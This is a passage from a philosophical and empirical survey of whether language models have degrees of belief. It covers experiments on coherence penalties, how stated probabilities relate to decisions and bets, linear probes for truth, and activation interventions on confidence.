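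*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes penalising incoherence during training and tests this experimentally. The first experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on factual questions and added a penalty equal to the profit the best bettor could make against pairs of its answers. Before training, the median profit from an event and its negation was 0.237. Training on the facts alone raised it to 0.331, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.003.

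In two of the four runs, however, the model became coherent by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth. A model can do this by giving every statement 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that are consistent with each other but not with the facts. A second experiment therefore added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. The median profit was then 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained on facts alone, and accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% and 83%. Eight of the ten runs passed the test for stability. The models also became more coherent about chains of comparisons, which the penalty did not cover.

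The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but in one of the four runs accuracy on facts dropped to 51%, about chance. The model also became almost completely certain about most items, which a penalty for incoherence does not discourage.

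## Experiments that compare stated probabilities with decisions

To find out whether a model acts on the probabilities it states, researchers ask it for a probability in one session and a decision about the same event in another, then check how well the stated probability explains the decision. Most of these decisions, such as diagnosing a patient, voting a player out of a game or declining to answer a question, are not bets. The results therefore bear most directly on as-if credences, the ones inferred from a system's choices.

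### Decisions that reveal more than the number

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) proposes two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions.

One condition is that the stated probability should contain all the information about the outcome that the decision reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate sessions, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the patients and clears the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the 60, the rates are 50% and 17%, so the model must have used information that separates ill patients from healthy ones and that its 30% left out. If its decisions had depended only on the 30% and on chance, about 30% of each group would have been ill. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If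 60 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would still pass as long as the rate was about 60% in both groups.

The other condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Researchers can test this without knowing how much the model values each action, because a linear program can search for values under which the model's decisions meet the condition.

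Both conditions hold for any agent that roughly maximises expected utility using its stated probabilities, even if its choices are partly random. Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse, that if a model meets both conditions, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some such agent who really has the stated probabilities. They compare passing to failing to refute the model's report, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

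In this framework, utility can depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's description. Without that restriction, one could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model did with each description. Representation theorems face the same triviality problem. But the restriction also allows an honest model to fail the test. Suppose a model underestimates how much age raises the risk of illness, but diagnoses older patients more readily because it treats a missed illness in them as worse. Among patients with the same stated probability, those it diagnoses will be ill more often. Yamin and colleagues accept this because observing the model's behaviour could not distinguish such a preference from a belief about older patients. They count any information about the illness in the model's decisions as part of its belief.

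The researchers tested four model settings on heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in crying babies, with 200 patient descriptions for each condition and five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and again from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model setting and condition.

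| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Conditions where decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the better models, then, the decisions added only a little information. But individual results varied widely around the averages. The reduction was about 30% for Llama on diabetes and 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease. Llama was also the only model whose decisions clearly shifted the wrong way, on fever. In the remaining six combinations, the data were compatible with decisions that sometimes didn't shift at all.

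Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, much as Potash did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A stated probability can therefore be a fair guide to what a model will do even when it is inconsistent with the model's other stated probabilities.

### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether one hidden number per case can predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case, rather than treating any single answer as the belief. If it can, describing the model as having a degree of belief is useful to an observer.

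The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the hidden werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

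Each of nine models gave 16 outputs for every case. Three were reports of likelihood: a number, a choice among five ranges and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or whether to vote to eliminate the player. The models received each question separately.

Let z be the hidden number for a case, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder assume that the stated probability varies randomly around z, and that for each decision

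log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z), with β above 0.

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case, so a model is always more likely to answer yes when z is higher. The 16 outputs are assumed to be independent given z, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

The researchers fitted these formulas on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they estimated z from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference, so one number was enough to capture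 what the answers had in common.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the formulas on new kinds of question. They fitted them on two domains and two ways of posing a decision, then predicted decisions in the third domain posed in the third way. The predictions remained accurate for the best models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but became considerably worse for the weaker ones.

A single stated probability was a good measure of z. It gave an observer over 90% of the predictive success above chance available from all the other outputs together in the best models, but much less in weak models.

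### The same choice as a threshold, a cost and a bet

Twelve of the 13 decisions were really four choices, each posed in three ways. In the kidney domain, one of the four went as follows:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

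If p is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. Screening everyone with that probability gives an average loss of 1 − p, and screening no one gives an average loss of 2p, so screening is also better above 1/3. The other three choices used ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The three versions agree for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average result. A risk-averse agent might want a higher probability before accepting the bet.

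Smolin and Wilder used the fitted formulas to calculate the value of z at which a model was equally likely to say yes or no. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they show in detail, this value was close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. It was further from the threshold for Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also responded differently to the different versions, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another description.

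This is a problem for anyone who measures credences by betting. Say a weak model takes 2-to-1 bets only on events it considers at least 0.45 probable. If an observer offers it such a bet on an event it rates at 0.4, the model will decline, and the observer will conclude that its credence is below 1/3. The model may be risk-averse, or it may have learned from its training text that prudent people avoid gambling. The offer may also have changed its estimate, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson warned. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the difference is irrational.

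These results suggest that even weaker models have something like degrees of belief, since one hidden number still helps to explain their choices, but that the models don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. This resembles the rescalings in Cox's theorem, except that a rescaling has to be the same wherever the system uses the number, whereas a model with framing effects needs one conversion for bets and another for costs.

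In the formulas, z depends on the average stated probability, so a model that always understated its real estimates would appear to have the wrong thresholds in every version. The betting version would still differ from the other two, because all three use the same z.

### A model and its running instances

A language model's parameters are fixed after training, but the text it works from differs between conversations and includes any reasoning it writes before answering. One can ascribe a credence to the model in general or to a running instance, meaning the model together with the text of its conversation. These credences can differ because the model generates its reasoning partly at random.

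Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each domain. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times for each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two instances with the same parameters and evidence could reach noticeably different estimates just because they had reasoned differently.

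The researchers also predicted some of an instance's answers, first from its other answers and then from those of a second instance that had reasoned differently about the same case. Predictions from the second instance were better than chance but generally worse than those from the instance's own answers. Part of the credence is therefore shared across instances of the model, and part forms as each instance reasons.

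An instance's choices can also change while it is reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b as it planned moves through a small maze and forced it to choose a direction. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through.

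Some of the contradictions that Filbry and colleagues found across separate chats may therefore have been disagreements between instances that reasoned differently but were each coherent.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a much weaker connection between stated confidence and action. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence in two ways, from the number it stated and from its output probabilities. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 to bet with, presented the site's current forecast as a market price, and told the model to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

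The logarithmic instruction has an exact solution, the same Kelly rule that links betting to next-token loss. A bettor with credence p in an event priced at a lower number m should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her money on it. If heads on a fair coin is priced at 0.25, she should stake 0.25/0.75, or a third. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin, so they understood the task.

On real questions, the models often bet against their own confidence. A model with a confidence of 0.6 should bet on "yes" if the price is 0.45, whatever amount it chooses. No model bet on the side its confidence favored in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases. Under the logarithmic instruction, most models' bets were further from the best bet given their confidence than a stake of zero would have been. Each model mostly picked the same side under both instructions,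 so the choices were not simply random.

The betting prompt differed from the confidence question in ways that could have caused some of the mismatch. It included the market price, which is evidence about the event. A sensible forecaster might move her estimate towards the price and so bet less. If she moved all the way, she would have no reason to prefer either side but would still have to bet. A smaller move would leave her with a reason to bet on the same side as before, so learning the price can't easily explain why the GPT models mostly chose the opposite side. The prompt also told the models to form a new estimate and let them reason, while the output probabilities came from a one-letter answer. The bets may therefore have followed estimates that the researchers never recorded.

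Pal and colleagues also ran a test without bets, in which a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model always did so, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the researchers measured confidence by output probabilities, but 0.59 when they measured it by the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer. A poor score may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong measure of the model's confidence. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing, but think it equally plausible that the models have no fixed confidence to measure.

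A bet also depends on more than a forecast. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents bet on matches at real odds. They mostly picked the same winners, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18.1% to a gain of 10.3% because they differed in how much they staked and how closely they considered the price. Someone who inferred their credences from the size of their bets would have mistaken differences in willingness to take risks for differences in belief.

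### Choices that barely respond to the stakes

A model that acts on its confidence should become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes grows. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models difficult exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a number of points that varied from prompt to prompt. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 100 points, the chance must be above 99%.

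The models kept answering almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.67, but its decision whether to answer matched what its confidence on the question implied only 26% of the time. Its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.54, whereas answering only when its stated confidence was above the threshold would have scored −0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

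If a model values points as instructed, answering despite a penalty of 100 means it acts as if it were at least 99% confident. More plausibly, it doesn't value the points that way. Training that rewards only correct answers never gives a model a reason to decline, so it could easily keep answering even when told about penalties. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later paper by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. When they do, an as-if credence calculated from the user's stakes will be wrong.

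Decisions can also change while stated probabilities barely move. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were given fabricated market-style evidence about things that nobody could know. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points, but the rate at which they committed to an answer moved by 48 points. The paper attributes this to the authoritative look of the evidence. Yamin and colleagues' tests could miss such an effect because fabricated evidence is unrelated to the outcome. Decisions that depend on it therefore contain no information about the outcome, and the tests would count the change as random variation in the model's choices.

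### Rewarding the decision without the number

Sun and colleagues separate two reasons for a bad decision. The stated probability may be wrong, or the decision may not follow from it. Suppose a false alarm loses 3 points and a missed event loses 7, so that acting is better when the probability is above 0.3. The true probability is 0.4, but the model states 0.2. Following the stated probability means not acting, which loses 2.8 points on average. Acting loses 1.8, so the error in the stated probability adds 1 point to the average loss. If the model acts anyway, it avoids this extra loss, which suggests that its decision drew on a different estimate from the one it stated.

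Sun and colleagues gave models tables of invented past cases, so that the true probabilities were known, and asked about a new case. GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning made no errors that caused a loss on the simplest tables. As the tables became more complicated, inaccurate probabilities caused most of the loss for models that had done well. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made decisions that didn't fit its stated probabilities, even on simple tables. When the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the action that probability implied if it used reasoning, and did so 87% to 90% of the time if it didn't.

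They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, on invented tables, hail forecasts and clinical notes. When the reward depended only on decisions, the decisions improved but the stated probabilities improved only slightly. When it depended only on stated probabilities, the probabilities improved but decisions made in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding decisions on some examples and stated probabilities on others improved both.

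The decision rewards covered nine cost settings, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If a model acts at every threshold up to 0.3 and at none from 0.4 upwards, its as-if credence is between 0.3 and 0.4. Good decisions at all nine thresholds therefore require a fairly precise as-if credence. Decisions also improved at thresholds that Sun and colleagues had left out of training, but the probabilities the same model stated when asked remained inaccurate. Selection for good performance can therefore improve the credences implied by a policy's decisions without much improving the ones it states.

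### Stronger models and less demanding tests

These studies appear to conflict partly because they tested models of different strength. Smolin and Wilder found the closest connection between stated probabilities and decisions in GPT-5.6 models, and Yamin and colleagues found small discrepancies in GPT-5. Pal and colleagues tested an older generation of models, several of them small. Smolin and Wilder gave every model the same questions and found a closer connection in more capable models.

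The tests also differ in how strict they are. Smolin and Wilder mainly measure whether a model puts cases in the right order. A model told to screen patients whose probability exceeds 0.2 can score very well even if it screens only those above 0.5, because the patients it screens still have higher stated probabilities than the ones it doesn't. Wang and colleagues' standard would count each decision not to screen a patient with a stated probability between 0.2 and 0.5 as a mistake. Pal and colleagues' test is stricter still when a model's confidence is close to the market price, because a shift of a few points in its estimate between prompts then changes which bet is right.

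Sun and colleagues also found that decisions fit stated probabilities less well without reasoning, and Smolin and Wilder told the model to reason first in every question. The tasks differ too, since judging whether a patient has kidney disease involves uncertainty about the world, while deciding whether to answer an exam question depends on the model's confidence in its own answer. Kumaran found that this confidence tracks a model's willingness to commit better than it tracks correctness. None of these studies gave GPT-5.6 Terra both tasks, so it is unclear whether it would respond to penalties in Wang and colleagues' exam as well as it responds to costs in a screening decision.

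### What one number per event leaves open

A single hidden number for one yes-or-no event can't violate additivity, because if z is 0.4, the number for the event not happening is 0.6 by definition. Smolin and Wilder could run their experiment on the dam forecaster, testing "raised", "surge" and "raised or surge" separately, and find that for each event a single number perfectly predicted all her decisions. Her three numbers would still be incoherent with one another, as the probabilities that models state for related events often are.

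Successful prediction also doesn't show that the answers share a source inside the network. If 16 separate programs were each trained to answer one of the questions about kidney disease, they would all respond to the patient's age and medical history. Their answers would rise and fall together, and one number per patient would predict them well, even though no single estimate had produced them. Predicting from the same piece of reasoning works better, but that doesn't rule out separate sources, because 16 programs that read the same reasoning would also be influenced by it in similar ways.

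Smolin and Wilder cite an interpretationist view on which a system has certain beliefs if and only if assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. On that view, there is a good case that the strongest models have credences about kidney disease and werewolves, whether or not the network computes one estimate and uses it for all 16 answers. Mentalists, who take credences to be real states that help to cause behaviour, would want to know whether it does. Smolin and Wilder leave that dispute open, and grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

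## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can record every activation in a network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a person. So they can investigate whether a network computes one estimate and uses it for many answers. A network whose internal states worked like degrees of belief could have credences without ever facing a bet, much as the Zen monk has beliefs about Everest without preferring anything. But those credences might not obey the probability axioms.

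### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives four criteria for such representations, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each of them to a degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on language models. For example, a model promised money for good forecasts can't receive it and may not care about it.

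Accuracy means that a probe's readings should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy alone isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes of a kind that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

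Uniformity means that the same way of reading the network should work for every subject, such as cities or numbers. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true from false sentences about cities differed between affirmative and negative sentences, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical criterion. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but people would struggle to find them.

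Use means that the network must rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Coherence requires the readings to roughly obey the probability axioms and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B generalized to sentences joined by "and" or "or", although less well to "or" sentences on three topics.

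Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, theories of rational belief require it, so a state that is supposed to explain a model's success should come close to it. Second, a good measuring method should give the same result for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" when someone swaps the two halves. Third, if two sentences with the same meaning, such as "7 is more than 2" and "2 is less than 7", gave very different readings, it would be hard to say what the model believed.

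### The risk of circularity

Herrmann and Levinstein support the first reason by citing Ramsey, de Finetti, Cox, Savage, Wald and Joyce, but whether those writers' arguments apply to trained networks is the point at issue. If a state must be roughly coherent to count as a credence, then any credences a network has are roughly coherent by definition. A network full of incoherent estimates would have no credences rather than bad ones. Whether a network has any states that meet the standard is still a factual question.

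A probe's coherence is weaker evidence about a network when researchers use coherence to train the probe. In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels for which statements were true. They trained each probe to assign a statement and its negation numbers that add up to about 1. A probe can do this by detecting any feature that flips when a sentence is negated, so its coherence on such pairs may reveal more about its training than about the network. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile.

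A better test is to train probes to recognise truth and then check whether their readings are coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 models. The probes classified statements about cities, drugs and word meanings as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A probe gave each statement three probabilities that added up to 1. Another probe did the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P".

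In the logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so it should never be more probable than P. This is one of four constraints on each pair of statements. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all four exactly, but most came close. The median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for word meanings.

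The probes may partly explain this near-coherence, because they learned to classify the "Given x, P" sentences from labels based on the same logic that supplies the constraints. Another kind of probe, which isn't designed to produce calibrated probabilities, gave larger departures from coherence. The subject matter may also have helped, since readings close to the truth are close to coherent. The models came nearest to coherence on cities, where the facts are clearest.

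### A Bayesian observer inside a transformer

For most questions, nobody knows what a network's credences should be. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by generating the training data themselves from a process with hidden states.

One of their illustrations is a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer knows this but doesn't know where in the cycle the source is, so she gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token she sees is a 1. The "1" step always produces a 1, whereas the random step does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the source was at the "1" step with probability 2/3 and at the random step with probability 1/3.

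Suppose a source repeatedly produces a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit, and an observer knows this cycle but initially gives equal probability to each position in it. If she sees 1 and then 0, she gives equal probability to the source being about to produce its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. If she sees 0 and then 1, she is certain that the random bit comes next. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but if it is a 0, the one after it must be a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases even while its next-token probabilities are the same, a requirement similar to the one in Nayebi's memory theorem.

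The observer's probabilities for three hidden states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a more complicated source called Mess3, which also has three hidden states. The points representing its observer's beliefs after different sequences form a fractal in the triangle.

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the source's next token without ever giving it the hidden states. For each input, they recorded 64 activations in the final layer and calculated the ideal observer's probabilities. They then used linear regression to look for one fixed set of weighted sums that would convert the activations into those probabilities. The converted activations closely reproduced the fractal.

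Several controls suggest that the regression did not create the pattern. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and a conversion fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the converted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another source produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. An observer of this source can be in 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's states matched distances between the observer's beliefs (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). In this case the beliefs could be read only by combining activations from all the layers.

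This is good evidence that a network can encode a probability distribution that nobody asked it for and no bet tested. It is weaker evidence that the encoded probabilities obey the axioms, because the converted activations would add up to 1 even for an untrained network. The observer's probabilities always add up to 1, and least-squares regression with a constant term preserves that sum. The experiment did find that the converted activations match the right distribution, so the network's states are coherent to the extent that they are accurate.

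The training data came from sources with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, an ideal observer's beliefs would have more dimensions than the network has, so the network could at best encode a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the encoded beliefs to update by Bayes' rule. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the three-bit source perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require a linear encoding.

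### Predictive states that are not probability distributions

In the Mess3 experiment, the network's compact state corresponded to probabilities of hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, show that this isn't always so. They trained ordinary networks on sequences of tokens, some from processes that no finite set of classical hidden states can generate. A single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can generate one of these processes, Bloch Walk. No finite quantum system can generate another, the Moon process, but a three-dimensional model in a more general mathematical framework can.

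Bloch Walk has four tokens. The best predictor needs to remember only two numbers, x and z, which are the coordinates of a point in a disc of radius 1. With the settings used in the experiment, the next-token probabilities are about

- 0.25 + 0.069z for token 0 and 0.25 − 0.069z for token 1;
- 0.25 + 0.069x for token 2 and 0.25 − 0.069x for token 3.

At the start both numbers are zero, so each token has a probability of 0.25. If the first token is a 1, z becomes about −0.27 and the probabilities become 0.23, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25. These probabilities are coherent, but z can't be a probability because it is negative.

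The point in the disc determines a coherent probability for every possible future sequence of tokens, so it is partly right to call −0.27 a probability on another scale, like log-odds. But the point doesn't determine how likely each hidden state is. A point in a triangle is a mixture of the three corners in exactly one way, whereas a point inside the disc is a mixture of edge points in infinitely many ways. Every edge point is a state of certainty, so these states have no unique probabilities.

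Riechers and colleagues found a linear conversion from activations to these points in transformers and in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. They compared the angles between pairs of network states with the angles between the ideal points, and R² was between 0.99 and 1 for all three sources. When they replaced the ideal points with a classical approximation based on the last three tokens, R² for Bloch Walk and Moon was between 0.36 and 0.56.

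A network can predict correctly using internal states that are not themselves probabilities. An observer could still describe such a network as having ordinary credences about infinitely many hidden states, since a classical model with that many states can generate the same data. But the network stores its information in a more compact form than that description implies. If the network has credences at all, the ones it most clearly has are about future tokens, and those are close to coherent because its predictions are good.

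### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues deny that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, because its internal states have to be useful for prediction but don't have to be true. On this view, the transformers trained on Mess3 have no beliefs about its hidden states, however closely their activations match an ideal observer's beliefs.

A model might acquire beliefs if its developers reward it for truthful answers, connect it to the world through a camera, or train it on text they selected for being true. Text that was true by luck wouldn't be enough. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they think is true, and leave open exactly how close the connection with truth has to be.

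They also propose a way to get credences from token probabilities, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes" and "indeed". Do the same for all the ways it might dissent. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model asked about p assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and gives an irrelevant reply with probability 0.2, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its credence in "not p" comes from a separate question, so it need not be 0.25. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because they think coherence should be a norm for credences and not part of their definition. Li and colleagues' similar readings from Qwen's first tokens show how large violations of coherence can be.

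Hofweber and colleagues use the accuracy argument to conclude that models aiming at truth ought to be coherent. The argument doesn't apply to a model that only has to learn its training text. If the text contradicts itself enough, the right response may be to give both a claim and its negation a credence of more than 0.5.

A chatbot has usually had both kinds of training, so it is hard to tell whether its incoherence is a failure to be rational or a success in learning from contradictory text. To separate the two, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked how contradictory the text was. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models, but a model that only reproduced the statistics of its training text would produce the same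 result.

### Doubts about attributing confidence

Keeling and Street agree that talk of a model's confidence is meant literally. Researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own uncertainty from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, and this distinction makes sense only if models can have credences.

Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. The best argument is that credences would explain abilities such as navigating a simulated building through text commands, though statistical patterns in language might explain those abilities too. A model's own reports of confidence are poor evidence, because it is trained to write like people, who have credences.

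Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. Among other methods, they criticise a formula almost identical to the one Hofweber and colleagues propose, partly because it leaves out hedged replies. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these replies on purpose, so that they can check separately whether a model's hedges match its credences. But a model that gave 0.03 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.96 to "perhaps" would get a credence of 0.75, based on only 4% of the probability.

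The result depends on the wording of the question and on temperature, a user-chosen setting that sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. Suppose the only relevant replies are "yes" and "no", and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between them, from 3:1 to 9:1, and raises the credence in "yes" from 0.75 to 0.9. Doubling the temperature instead lowers it to 0.63. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1. This removes a distortion but doesn't explain why the resulting number should measure a credence.

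Hofweber and colleagues' argument for coherence is about internal states that aim at truth. It supports coherence in their formula's numbers only if those numbers track the internal states, and Keeling and Street doubt that they do. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the formula is a definition and so can't mismeasure anything, but their argument would still depend on that connection. They say the formula covers only "revealed belief" and would not work for a model that lies.

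### Changing the state to see whether decisions change

If an internal state is a credence, changing it should change the system's decisions the way a change of belief would. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers shifted the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that the model uses the state as a belief.

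Such tests are difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals, which researchers may not know. This is less of a problem for networks trained on a known hidden process, where a belief about the hidden state implies exact probabilities for the next tokens. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore adds an intervention to the kind of experiment Shai and colleagues ran, changing a proposed internal state and checking whether the network's predictions change as the process implies.

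Some evidence from language models links internal readings to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired statements with similar probabilities, one of which the model continued to believe under more of the conditions x. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer moved more, on average, on the less stable statement when a user disagreed three times. The difference was statistically clear in only 11 of the 30. This is a correlation, and something else about the statements might explain both the readings and the behaviour.

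Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the activations directly. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the output probability of each answer, rescaled to match the model's accuracy. When they repeated the questions with an option to abstain, the model abstained more often where this probability had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when the probability had been about 0.77.

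They ran the intervention on Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction in activation space. They then added or subtracted a small amount of this direction while the model worked on 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the direction and 7.0% when they added it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

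This shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that it encodes a credence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The direction might encode willingness to answer, which a more cautious model would have less of even if it were equally confident. They also calculated that 67.1% of the effect came through a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But they measured this shift from the output probabilities of the options the model was choosing between. Since the model picks the most probable option, the shift is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

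A more specific test could separate belief from caution. Suppose researchers find a state in a chatbot that seems to encode how likely a storm surge is, and they increase it. If the state is a credence, the chatbot should become more willing both to recommend closing a floodgate and to bet that a surge will come. If the state encodes caution, the chatbot should recommend closing the gate but refuse the bet.

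The same experiment could test coherence. As the credence in a surge rises, the credence in no surge should fall by the same amount, and the credence in "raised or surge" should never be lower than the credence in a surge. If the decisions changed but these other readings did not, the chatbot would have a state that guides its actions as a credence would but does not obey the probability axioms.
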